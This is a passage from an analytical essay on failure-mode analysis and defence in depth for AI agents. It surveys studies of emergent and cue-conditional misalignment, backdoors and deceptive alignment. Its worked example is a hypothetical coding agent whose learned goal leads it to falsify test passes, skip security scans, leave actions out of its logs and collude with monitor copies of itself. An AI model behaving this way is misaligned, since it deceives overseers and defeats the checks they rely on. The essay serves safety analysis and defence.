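where each s is one component's share of the variation. D is 8 if all the components matter equally and 1 if a single component accounts for everything. EMERGE gave 1.63, compared with 7.38 when the researchers shuffled the data.

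Deception departed most from the common pattern, followed by CBRN. The AI graders also agreed least with human labels on these two behaviours. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two graders scored 0.44 and 0.36 for deception and 0.30 each for CBRN, and each averaged about 0.6 across all eight behaviours. Grading error could therefore explain some of the apparent independence of deception and CBRN.

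Most research on emergent misalignment reports a single rate, the share of misaligned answers to eight questions selected by Betley and colleagues. In EMERGE, this rate tracked the average shift well but left 40.5% of the variation in the eight-behaviour profiles unexplained. When two fine-tuned models had identical rates, the largest gap between them on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, four times what sampling error would produce. Models trained on insecure code had an average rate of 0.00 on the eight questions, yet their discrimination scores shifted by 0.18, a change that an analyst relying on the single rate would have missed.

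The 40.5% is consistent with the 77.5% because the researchers calculated the 77.5% after subtracting each dataset's average profile, which removes differences in what the datasets teach. The remaining differences are mostly between models, and these were very large. Ministral-3-14B had an average shift of 0.565, while Qwen3.8-27B had one of 0.001. The common dimension may therefore largely reflect how strongly the fine-tuning affected each model.

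The researchers suspect that Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed because of its unusual architecture. Their fine-tuning method adjusted the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers. If so, the model might be as vulnerable as the others to a different kind of training. They also trained each combination only once, so they can't tell how much the results depend on random variation.

### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

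A disposition can affect many behaviours but be active only part of the time. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the researchers asked the same questions but told the model to write its answer inside a Python template, the rate rose to 25.0%. With the template, the rate was 22.3% even for a mixture with only 20% insecure code.

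The cue can be non-technical. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

Dubiński and colleagues also revisited the control in which users ask for insecure code for teaching purposes, which had seemed to prevent broad misalignment. GPT-4.1 trained on this data gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect (0.3%). Further training on good conversations worked better. After 10,000 such examples, a GPT-4o model first trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time,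 even with the coding template.

In engineering terms, the cue is a coupling factor. Suppose a company's agent has a disposition that only code activates. It could affect the login page, the program repair and the database, while the agent's emails to customers stay harmless. A thousand good emails would then provide almost no evidence about its behaviour on coding tasks. Averaging over all the agent's work would make the coding failures look less connected than they are, and would suggest a connection with the emails that doesn't exist.

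A disposition can also affect answers to some questions much more than others, even without any special cue. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, training on insecure code instead of secure code lowered alignment scores by 32.1 percentage points when the user offered to grant the model a wish, but by 2.1 points when the user complained about her husband.

Instructions can affect value alignment scores more than the choice of model does. *EigenBench* (2025) reports an experiment that combined five models with five instructions, such as acting as a utilitarian or a Taoist. The instruction explained 79% of the variance in the scores, and the model explained 21%. Models unsurprisingly follow explicit instructions about their character, but the 21% suggests that some of a model's disposition persists across instructions.

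### Failures that change from one attempt to the next

Hägele and colleagues found that models were inconsistent between attempts, which is another reason to doubt a single stable cause. However, they chose tasks with clear targets, such as exam questions and software tests, and believed that the models' training had not rewarded the wrong thing on them. They worry that where developers do reward the wrong thing, consistent error would dominate as models become more capable. The invented goal "make the score look good" is such a case.

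Inconsistent answers can also have innocent causes, such as an ambiguous question or a model that has no preference between the options. For *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) wrote 175 questions meant to exclude both explanations, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each question 20 times and had an AI judge sort the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. The 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models they tested took an average of 1.06 positions per question, where 1 means complete consistency.

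A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions. When the researchers asked it to describe itself, its 20 answers described five incompatible identities. Another version, which others had reported as adopting an Adolf Hitler persona, was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when asked who it was. This looks more like a tendency to mention Hitler than a stable character.

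These results weaken the case for treating fine-tuned models as examples of a steady misaligned goal. Some of the inconsistency may come from general damage to the models' abilities, since the insecure-code model also lost 16 percentage points on a school mathematics test. But several other fine-tuned models contradicted themselves without any such loss.

When Graham and colleagues mixed harmless data into the politically slanted economics used to train two models, the models' consistency returned to normal. Dubiński and colleagues also mixed in harmless data, which hid misalignment until a cue appeared. Ordinary training also mixes good and bad examples, so it might produce models that are consistent in most tests but still have a misaligned disposition tied to certain contexts. This is a conjecture, because the two groups used different data and measured different things.

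### Why correlation across models doesn't establish a common cause

Suppose that half of all AI models come from careful developers and half from careless ones. The careful developers' models fail each of two tests 1% of the time, and the careless developers' models fail each test 10% of the time. The failure rates on the two tests are perfectly correlated across models, because a model that does worse on one test always does worse on the other. But within any one model the two failures are independent, so a careless developer's model fails both tests only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time.

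The correlation is still useful for prediction. A customer who doesn't know which kind of model they have should expect a 5.5% chance of failure on the second test. If the model fails the first test, the chance rises to 9.2%, because the model probably came from a careless developer. But fixing the first failure won't fix the second, though it might if both came from one learned goal.

Researchers could also make the opposite mistake and overlook a shared cause because the behaviours are uncorrelated. If every model had the same misaligned goal to the same degree, the goal would create no differences between models and therefore no correlation, even if it caused most of the failures.

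*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) shows how easy it is to confuse the two levels. Its factor analysis of responses to harmful requests found one dominant dimension, and it concludes from this that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism. Factor analysis alone can't establish this, because developers who train carefully against one harm may also train carefully against the others, which could produce the same result. The paper also cites studies that traced refusal to a single direction in networks' internal activity, and these support its conclusion better.

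To find a common cause within one model, researchers have to change something and see which behaviours change too. Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual training with health conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as honesty and caution, then compared it with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training. The model trained on health conversations did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On impossible coding tasks, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

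In a related experiment with conversations from many fields, the researchers kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of good traits, and the model did not improve significantly on any of ten evaluations. The reward for good traits seems to have caused the improvement. This is much better evidence of a shared cause than a correlation between finished models, but the researchers were improving a model deliberately, and the result doesn't establish what causes an ordinary model's failures.

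Another approach is to change the situation instead of the model. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute built 11 workplace simulations in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended shutting the model down. They independently varied 12 features, including whether the model's goals conflicted with those of the humans, collected 628,653 samples from 23 models, and estimated how much each feature changed the odds of misbehaviour.

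Giving the model a goal or creating a conflict of goals increased misbehaviour in 92% of the cases with a clear effect. This consistency suggests a general tendency rather than a quirk of one simulation. But whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything made little difference, which Järviniemi and colleagues take as some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences. The researchers also had to adjust the simulations to get enough misbehaviour to study, so the results may not carry over to ordinary use.

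The experiment doesn't measure how often one model's failures coincide, because each simulation gave the model one main opportunity to misbehave. If each session included several opportunities, researchers could compare sessions with and without a conflict of goals to see whether false reports, skipped checks and hidden messages increased together.

### Whether the figures can stand in for a beta factor

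It would be convenient to take the 0.54 from Petrova and Burden, or OpenAI's 0.107, and use it as the beta factor, β. This would be a mistake, because those figures describe how models' average scores vary, whereas β describes how often failures happen together. Three invented cases, solved with the formula for the beta-factor model, show how far apart the two can be:

| Case | Correlation of failure rates across models | β for two failures |
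|---|---|---|
| 1% of agents have a goal that makes them fail each task half the time; the rest fail 0.5% of the time | 1 | about 0.25 |
| Half of models fail each test 10% of the time; the other half fail 1% of the time | 1 | about 0.04 |
| All agents are identical; a cue in 1% of sessions makes each failure 50% likely, and otherwise each is 0.5% likely | None, since the agents don't differ | about 0.25 within a session |

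The first case is the shared-goal model, and the second is the example of careful and careless developers. Both have a perfect correlation, but β is six times as high in the first. The third case has no correlation across agents, yet its failures coincide within a session as often as the first case's failures coincide within an agent.

Petrova and Burden's published pass rates allow a rough estimate of the missing information, which is how much failure rates differ between models compared with how common failures are. If any grade below 4 counts as a failure, the 24 models failed an average of 36% of scenarios. When a randomly chosen model fails one random scenario, the probability that it will fail another rises to about 41%. One failure therefore makes the next only a little more likely, even though the behaviours are strongly correlated.

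Even this figure covers only the coupling that comes from differences between models, not failures that coincide because of a shared cue. It is also based on frequent, mostly mild failures. The rare, serious failures that matter most in a safety case could have a different pattern.

A real estimate of β would need records like those nuclear engineers use for the alpha-factor model. Researchers would run many separately trained models through long sessions with several chances to fail, and count how many sessions had one failure, two failures or more. Until such data exist, an analyst should check whether the conclusions hold over a wide range of β. The existing studies can help decide which rows deserve a separate value. Candidates include self-preservation and tasks that share a cue, such as those involving code.

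## What a shared goal does to the list of failure modes

If an analyst suspects that a coding agent has learned a wrong goal, the obvious places to record it in the worksheet are the failure mode column and the cause column, but it fits badly in both.

### A worksheet for a coding agent

Suppose the company's analyst has filled in these five rows. All the entries are invented. Ratings for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D) run from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst, and an occurrence rating of 3 means a probability of about 1%. The monitor is a second copy of the same model.

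| Row | Failure mode | Cause | How the company would notice | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent skips the security scan | Insecure code in the training data | A reviewer reads the changes that the agent's summary marks as risky | 8 | 3 | 4 | 96 |
| 2 | Agent reports a test pass that didn't happen | Misreading of test output | A script reruns a random tenth of the tests | 7 | 3 | 3 | 63 |
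| 3 | Agent opens a restricted file | Permissions too loose | Staff read the agent's activity log | 6 | 3 | 3 | 54 |
| 4 | Monitor lets a harmful change through | Weak monitor | An auditor reads the decisions that the monitor marks as doubtful | 9 | 3 | 5 | 135 |
| 5 | Agent leaves steps out of its activity log | Unclear log format | The monitor compares the log with the agent's work | 4 | 3 | 4 | 48 |

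On these figures the company should work on the monitor first and the activity log last.

*An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) sets out a procedure in which each of the three ratings applies to a single failure mode. The analyst has nowhere to record that all five occurrence ratings might be too low for the same reason, such as a learned goal of making the score look good.

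### The goal as a row of its own

Touzet and colleagues give the goal its own row in an example of how FMEA could apply to AI. The component is the system's alignment mechanism, such as training on human feedback. The failure mode is "Deceptive alignment occurs", which usually means that a model behaves well in training while pursuing a different goal. The cause is that training rewards outputs that trick human reviewers. The effect is that the system takes harmful, unprompted actions to achieve its goals, causing economic or physical damage.

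An engineer can't do much with an effect listed as "harmful actions", because it could mean a skipped scan, a deleted log or something nobody has thought of, and each would need a different safeguard. The row for the Shuttle's relief valve listed a burst helium line as the effect, so designers knew what to protect and what to test. A failure mode is also supposed to be observable, and nobody observes a goal directly.

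The analyst could make the effect column more definite by listing rows 1 to 5 in it. The single-failure rule allows this, since an analyst may follow the consequences of one failure as far as they go. But the occurrence ratings of those five rows should already include failures caused by the goal, so they would be counted twice. The list would also include only failures the analyst had already thought of.

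The ratings have a similar problem, because almost any hidden goal would get the same ones. Touzet and colleagues rate deceptive alignment as catastrophic, with a low but non-zero occurrence and an extremely low chance of detection. A row with these ratings would stay near the top of the list without pointing to a particular repair. They argue that the extreme score justifies investing in further risk quantification and mitigation. This is reasonable if the row is a reminder to investigate, and they offer the row only as an illustration. Deceptive alignment fits better in their example of another method, a bow-tie diagram, which lists it among the causes of people losing control of an AI agent.

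### The goal as a repeated cause

The analyst could instead add "misaligned goal" to the cause column of all five rows, beside the ordinary cause in each.

Five occurrence ratings on the worksheet now reflect the same uncertainty. Suppose the analyst is 90% confident that each rating is high enough. If the ratings could be wrong only for unrelated reasons, the chance that all five are too low would be 1 in 100,000. If they all depend on the belief that the agent has no such goal, the chance is 10%. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the same mistake in safety research. In its example, an AI agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, and anyone who ignores the correlation between the papers' uncertainties will be overconfident.

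Repeated causes already appear in published worksheets. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, carried out three FMEAs on a product that generates images from text. In the one on training data, "Wrong filter thresholds are set" is the cause of two failures:

| Failure mode | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter lets some sensitive data through | 9 | 7 | 5 | 315 |
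| Filter also removes harmless data | 8 | 7 | 2 | 112 |

A lax filter produces the first failure and a strict filter produces the second, so these are different causes, though they look like one that the analysts scored twice. Tightening the filter would reduce the first failure and increase the second. Matching words in the cause column are therefore not enough to show that two failures would happen together, or that one repair would fix both.

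*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* gives a clearer case of multiple counting. It used severity levels adapted from FMEA to sort the findings of automatic monitors on an AI system that checks financial documents. One stage of the system treated every document as an invoice, and over 220 runs this defect alone produced 10,057 of the 10,453 findings. The sorting rules rated all of these as marginal and sent them to automatic tracking, with no human review. Of the 243 findings that did go to people, 220 came from stray files in the test set-up. Two causes thus accounted for more than 98% of the findings.

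The invoice defect also hid other problems. The researchers planted an error in each of 100 sets of documents, but the monitors' output looked the same with or without the errors. The full method also rates how much of the system a failure affects. That rating might have drawn attention to such a widespread defect, but the experiment sorted findings by severity alone.

The researchers knew about the defect from the start, and it left an obvious pattern of about 46 findings in every run. A learned goal would be harder to recognise because it affects behaviour only when an available action would advance it.

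### Detection ratings that depend on other rows

The agent in row 3 writes the log that staff use to catch it. The detection rating of 3 assumes that the log is complete, but in row 5 it isn't. Row 5 in turn relies on the monitor, which fails in row 4.

Suppose that staff notice 90% of the restricted-file openings that appear in the log, and that an incomplete log always hides the opening. If the failures in rows 3 and 5 are independent, the log is incomplete 1% of the time and staff catch about 89% of openings. In the shared-goal model, an agent that opens a restricted file has about a 25% chance of also leaving steps out of its log, so staff catch about 67%. If the agent opened the file because of the goal, they catch 45%.

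The Department of Defense anticipated part of this problem. It required analysts to record false readings from broken instruments and to consider whether a more serious failure could produce the same symptoms. An analyst who applied this to row 2 would note that a false test report looks the same whether the agent misread the output or misreported it to get a better score. But the goal gives the agent a reason both to open the file and to leave that action out of the log, while a broken gauge is normally a separate fault from the one it fails to show.

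The severity column has a related weakness. Row 5 gets a 4 because a missing log entry does little harm by itself. But if the missing entry would have shown the agent opening a restricted file, its absence could let the agent keep opening such files for months.

### Local repairs

If the analyst never considers a goal, each row gets a repair for its listed cause. The company removes insecure code from the training data, trains the agent to read test output, tightens permissions, replaces the monitor with a larger model trained the same way, and clarifies the log format. The Department of Defense defined corrective action as a change that corrects the cause of a failure or a design deficiency, and all five repairs meet that definition if the causes in the table are right.

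Tighter permissions keep the agent out of the file whatever its reason for wanting it. The other repairs help only if the agent was trying to do its job and lacked the means. Suppose they remove all the ordinary causes in the other four rows. In the shared-goal model, the probability of each failure falls from about 1% to 0.5%, so the worksheet looks better. But all the remaining failures come from the goal, and if one occurs, the chance of any particular other failure is 50%, compared with 25% before the repairs.

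*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) contains the most detailed recent proposal for applying the method to AI. Its summary table gives causes, detection signals and controls for 12 failure modes, including hallucination, unsafe actions and memory poisoning. No row lists a learned goal as a cause. For example, the causes listed for unsafe actions are ambiguous operating procedures, excessive permissions, a mistaken target and no way to undo the action.

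The table also has no column for causes that several rows share, although Pan and colleagues recognise the problem in the surrounding text. They write that one cause can contribute to failures at several levels of a system. They also warn against multiplying the reliabilities of agents that run on the same model, because such agents often fail together.

An engineer who followed the table would still get some protection against a learned goal, because several of the table's controls work regardless of why the agent misbehaves. These include giving the agent as few permissions as possible and having an independent gate check its actions. Pan and colleagues recommend restricting an agent's authority as if it were an untrusted service account.

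### Failures that nobody listed

If the company starts using the agent to compare suppliers, the agent may invent a quotation to make its recommendation look well supported. The worksheet has no row for this failure, yet the goal makes it about as likely as the failures in the table.

Even long lists of failure modes miss some failures. Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, worked with staff from across the company on an FMEA of existing agents and ones the team expected to see. That analysis led to Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems Whitepaper*. The team had already published a list for older AI systems in 2019, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) revised the agent list based on a year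 of red teaming.

Some methods for listing failure modes deliberately leave out hidden causes. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) treats incidents as the same failure mode if the same concrete mitigation could detect or prevent them, and it requires evidence in the record for every mode. This is sensible for planning repairs. But the coding agent's false reports and its opening of restricted files need different mitigations, so they would count as two modes, and a suspected goal would not count as a mode until the record contained evidence for it.

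One advantage of a shared goal is that tests in familiar contexts provide evidence about new ones. Suppose the company tests the agent once on each of the five tasks, before installing any repairs, and sees no failures. In the shared-goal model, the probability that the agent has the goal falls from 1% to about 0.03%, and the probability of the invented quotation falls from 1% to about 0.5%. If the failures were independent, the probability of the quotation would stay at 1%.

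The company loses this evidence if it installs blocks before it counts failures. If the blocks stop all five failures whether or not the agent has the goal, a clean record leaves both probabilities at 1%. The company can avoid this problem by recording attempts as well as failures, because an agent that asks for a restricted file and is refused provides as much evidence as one that gets the file. But even a record of attempts will be misleading if the goal depends on a cue that is missing from the tests, as in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues.

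### The chance of any failure and the chance of all

Suppose a worksheet has ten failure modes, each with a probability of 1%. If they are independent, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, and the probability of all ten is 0.01¹⁰, which is negligible. If a single cause produces all ten or none, both probabilities are 1%. The shared-goal model falls in between:

| | At least one failure | At least five failures | All ten failures |
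|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9.6% | 1 in 41 million | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| Shared-goal model | 5.8% | 0.6% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Fully shared cause | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The average number of failures is about 0.1 in every case. A shared cause can therefore reduce the chance of at least one failure while making it far more likely that all the failures happen together.

If any one of the ten failures would be a disaster, such as publishing customers' passwords, the company is better off when the failures share a cause, because the chance of at least one failure is then 1% instead of 9.6%. If the company can recover from any one failure but not from five at once, a shared cause is much worse. The coding agent is closer to the second case, since people could quickly correct a false test report if the log and the monitor still worked.

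The comparison assumes that the 1% in each row already includes the goal's contribution. An analyst who based the ratings only on ordinary causes would have to add it. If the goal has a probability of 1% and always produces all ten failures, the probability of at least one failure rises from 9.6% to 10.5%, and the probability of all ten rises from almost nothing to 1%. The shared cause then brings no benefit, because it adds to the ordinary risks instead of accounting for part of them.

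### Assuming the goal and redoing the worksheet

The exceptions to the single-failure rule suggest a way to fix the analysis. A hidden goal is like the seized bearing in the standby pump, so the analyst can assume it is already there and study each failure together with it. For undetected failures, the Department of Defense also told analysts to check whether the operator would see any sign of a second failure. Its standard didn't cover software, so applying it to an agent is an analogy, but the procedure is easy to adapt. The analyst assumes that the agent and its copies want the score to look good, then goes through every row again.

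| Row | What happens to the original check | S | D | S × D | A check that should still work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent can leave the risky change out of its summary | 8 | 4 → 7 | 32 → 56 | The build system runs the scan itself |
| 2 | Still works, if the agent can't predict which tests the script will rerun | 7 | 3 | 21 | The same script |
| 3 | Agent can leave the opening out of its log | 6 | 3 → 8 | 18 → 48 | The operating system blocks the file |
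| 4 | Monitor can avoid marking the decision as doubtful | 9 | 5 → 9 | 45 → 81 | The auditor draws a random sample of all decisions |
| 5 | Monitor has the same goal as the agent | 4 → 7 | 4 → 9 | 16 → 63 | The operating system writes the log |

The table leaves out occurrence because the analyst takes the goal as given. The severity of row 5 rises because a missing log entry is now likely to conceal something else.

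The activity log moves from last place to second, ahead of the skipped scan and the restricted file. Row 2 keeps its ratings, because its check never relied on the agent's cooperation, but it drops to last. In the other rows, the new checks take a decision away from the agent or its copy, such as which changes a reviewer reads or which actions go into the log.

The same idea can protect against some failures that have no row. Pan and colleagues want every tool call, request for credentials and external message to pass through a checkpoint the agent can't disable or alter. If the checkpoint blocks everything the company hasn't explicitly allowed, nobody needs to foresee each forbidden action. It would not stop the invented supplier quotation, though, because the company has allowed the agent to write recommendations.

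Redoing the worksheet also takes less work than studying combinations of failures, because each goal the analyst assumes adds only one more pass through the rows.

The main difficulty is that nobody knows the agent's goal. An agent whose goal is to finish as fast as possible would also skip the scan, but it would have no particular reason to hide this, so the log might still be a good check. An agent whose goal is to keep copies of itself in use might write excellent code and falsify only the tests that compare it with a possible replacement. The analyst can repeat the exercise for several goals and favour checks that work for most of them, but the real goal may not be among those tried.

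Assuming the worst possible goal doesn't solve this, because every check the agent could influence would then fail, and the company would have to isolate the agent from almost everything or stop using it. The analyst would also have to decide what the agent can do, since a check that stops today's model might not stop the next one.

The other difficulty is that the redone worksheet has no occurrence column. When there was no failure data, the Department of Defense let analysts choose from five levels of probability, from "frequent" to "extremely unlikely", but an analyst has little basis for choosing a level for a learned goal. The worksheet can show which checks depend on the agent's good behaviour, but not how much the company should spend on replacing them.

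A break-even calculation gives a partial answer. Suppose that moving the activity log out of the agent's control costs $10,000 and would prevent a loss of $5 million, and that an agent with the goal has a 50% chance of causing that loss. The change is worth making if

p × 0.5 × $5,000,000 > $10,000

where p is the probability of the goal. This works out at p > 0.4%. A company that puts the probability at 1% should make the change, and one that puts it at 0.1% should not, unless the new log has other benefits. The company still has to make a judgement, but only about whether the probability is above or below 0.4%.

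### Whether other methods fill the gap

A defender of FMEA can reply that nobody meant it to be used alone. The 2006 international standard referred engineers to other methods for dependent failures, and aircraft makers have separate reviews for shared causes. Touzet and colleagues note that analysts often combine several techniques for complex systems. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people who manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning in industry. The interviewees saw FMEA and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) as complementary, and the paper concludes that such methods are necessary but not enough.

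This is a good answer to anyone who thinks FMEA is useless for AI. The method was never supposed to find every shared cause, and its description of what happens when a log or a monitor fails is still useful. But the defence works only if a company also uses a method that can find a learned goal, and the methods usually paired with FMEA may not find one.

For the image generator, Rismani and colleagues did an STPA alongside each of their three FMEAs. With STPA they found problems they had missed with FMEA, such as one team sending its filtering requirements to another too late. The STPA tables have a column for each hazard, so a reader can see that this delay could lead to all three hazards under study. An FMEA worksheet could have similar columns for shared causes.

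Rismani and colleagues applied neither method inside the model, however, because they found it hard to divide the model into components or describe it as a control structure. A research scientist in the earlier interviews explained that large models often spread their key functions through the network, without clear boundaries between them. Adding a second method therefore doesn't help much if neither method examines the inside of the model.

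Engineers reviewing aircraft also have the advantage of knowing many of the shared causes in advance. They have seen fires and burst tyres, so they can trace what each would damage. AI developers have no comparable catalogue of learned goals. A company could still apply Dung and Mai's question about shared failure modes to its own worksheet by adding a column for whether each check would still work if the agent had a particular goal. To fill in that column, people would need to know who writes the log, who picks the auditor's sample, and which model the monitor runs on. They can fill in the standard FMEA columns without knowing any of this.

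## What a shared goal does to arguments from redundancy

A company that knows its checks are imperfect can still argue that several would have to fail at once for harm to occur. AI developers usually call this defence in depth. Like adding a second cooling pump, it relies on redundancy, so its value depends on what the safeguards have in common.

### The argument as developers make it

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that no single measure is likely to make AI safe. OpenAI therefore layers its defences so that "all of them would need to fail for a safety incident to occur", an approach it takes from aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles.

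OpenAI's plans from 2026 have the same structure. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, covers monitoring, alignment and security. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes "defense in depth across the model lifecycle", with closed environments for models in research, alignment tests and close monitoring for models used internally, and protection against misuse and misalignment for released models.

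Other developers reason similarly. Dung and Mai note that Google DeepMind appeals to defence in depth when discussing misuse, and the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers adopting the strategy to limit the impact of individual safeguard failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends "layers of independent safeguards" and gives the example of a safety-trained model combined with input filters, output filters and content monitors. It compares these layers to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which fully prevents infection alone.

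Vaccines, masks and hand-washing fail for largely separate reasons, such as a new strain of a virus or a badly fitting mask, but someone who distrusts health officials may skip all three. A misaligned goal could similarly defeat several of a model's safeguards at once. OpenAI lists several safeguards that it adds in training, including teaching a model safety values and how to handle conflicting instructions, and making it robust to adversarial inputs. These all act on the same set of weights. Its other safeguards, such as information security, depend much less on the model's dispositions.

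OpenAI claims only that stacking layers reduces the odds of a failure getting through. This is true unless the safeguards all fail in exactly the same cases. How much the odds fall depends on how often the safeguards fail together.

Dung and Mai give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, that probability is 0.1, the same as for one of them alone and ten times that of a single technique that fails with probability 0.01.

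A small amount of dependence removes most of the benefit of redundancy. If 1% of each technique's failures come from a cause that disables all ten, the beta-factor model gives a joint failure probability of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, which is ten million times the probability for independent failures.

### Three safeguards in the shared-goal model

Suppose the company relies on three safeguards to stop its coding agent from releasing a harmful change. The agent checks its own work, a second copy reviews the code, and a third copy monitors what the agent does. Each should be enough by itself, and all three run on the same weights.

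As before, the goal is present with probability 0.01. Each safeguard fails with probability 0.5 if the goal is present and 0.005 if it is absent. The probability that all three fail is

P(all three fail) = 0.01 × 0.5³ + 0.99 × 0.005³ ≈ 0.00125

Each safeguard has an overall failure probability of 0.00995, so an engineer who assumed independence would calculate the probability that all three fail as 0.00995³, or about 0.000001. The true probability is roughly 1,270 times as high. If all three do fail, the probability that the agent has the goal is about 99.99%.

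The extra safeguards still help. One safeguard fails about once in 100 cases, and all three fail together about once in 800, so adding the other two makes failure about eight times rarer. If the safeguards failed independently, adding them would make it about ten thousand times rarer.

The result depends on how strongly the goal affects each safeguard:

| P(safeguard fails) if the goal is present | P(one safeguard fails) | P(all three fail) | P(all three fail) if independent | Ratio |
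|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.4% | 1 in 137 | 1 in 370,000 | about 2,700 |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 1 in 800 | 1 in 1 million | about 1,270 |
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 1 in 730,000 | 1 in 6.2 million | about 8.5 |

At 0.9, three safeguards fail together about half as often as one fails alone, so they give the company little more protection than one would. At 0.05, independence is still a poor approximation, but a joint failure is so rare that the company may not mind.

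Adding more safeguards of the same kind is inefficient. A fourth would halve the probability of joint failure in the middle row, and the company would need 14 in total to reach the one in a million it thought it had with three. The company would do much better to replace one of the three with a safeguard that fails 1% of the time whether or not the agent has the goal. All three would then fail together about once in 40,000 cases.

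Even a much less reliable replacement would be worthwhile. If it failed 10% of the time, again regardless of the goal, the joint failure probability would be about 1 in 4,000, a fifth of the probability with the original three. Dung and Mai make the same point without numbers, arguing that research should often favour techniques with uncorrelated failures over more reliable techniques that tend to fail with the rest.

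These figures assume that once the goal is present, the safeguards fail independently. If they also tend to fail on the same tasks, the probability of joint failure could be as high as 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 1 in 200.

### Which alignment techniques fail in the same conditions

Dung and Mai assessed seven AI safety techniques against seven failure modes. They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. In an FMEA worksheet, most of these conditions would belong in the cause column. Their definition is useful for studying redundancy because it focuses on conditions that could defeat several techniques at once.

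Five of the conditions are an unwillingness to pay for safety, very large or sudden gains in capability, collusion between AI systems, emergent misalignment, and tasks that are about as hard to check as to do. The other two are the closest to a misaligned learned goal. One is deceptive alignment that appears early in training. The other is dangerous generalisation, in which a model behaves well in training but has learned something that leads it astray elsewhere, as the sphere agent did. For these two, the table in Dung and Mai's paper comes to this:

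| Technique | How it should work | Early deceptive alignment | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | People rate outputs, and training favours the kind they rate highly | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) | An AI model rates the outputs using written principles | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
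| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | Not vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Not vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and a new model learns from the combined result | Not vulnerable | Vulnerable |

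RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are easy to add to current training, but they share five of the seven failure modes, including emergent misalignment. A developer who uses all three therefore gets little protection from redundancy against those five. Scientist AI is the only technique that avoids both conditions in the table, because a system without goals has no hidden goal to protect. However, Dung and Mai expect such systems to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong incentive not to use them.

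The entry for iterated amplification in Dung and Mai's table is doubtful. They mark the technique as safe from deception and collusion there, but write in the text that the AIs working on different subtasks may be prone to both. Later in the paper, when they discuss deceptive alignment, they name only debate and Scientist AI as exceptions. If the text is right, five of the seven techniques are vulnerable to deceptive alignment, and all five are also vulnerable to dangerous generalisation.

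Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining debate with representation engineering, because each covers most of the other's weaknesses. For example, debate is vulnerable to collusion but not to deceptive alignment, and the reverse is true of representation engineering. Both are vulnerable to dangerous generalisation, so combining them doesn't protect against it. Deceptive alignment and collusion might also occur together. A model that hides a goal from researchers may be more likely to cooperate with a copy of itself in a debate, in which case one learned goal could defeat both techniques.

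Dung and Mai call these theoretical judgements exploratory and uncertain. The entries have no probabilities, so counting them doesn't give an estimate of risk. The analysis also leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, which make up much of what developers mean by defence in depth.

Dung and Mai do cite one experiment in which several techniques failed against the same disposition. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) studied models with a backdoor, a hidden tendency to misbehave when the prompt contains a particular trigger. They found that RLHF, fine-tuning on helpful, harmless and honest answers, and adversarial training (practice at resisting attacks) could together fail to remove it. Because the researchers planted the backdoor themselves, the experiment is evidence about whether safeguards can remove a disposition, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training creates one.

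### Shared errors among AI judges

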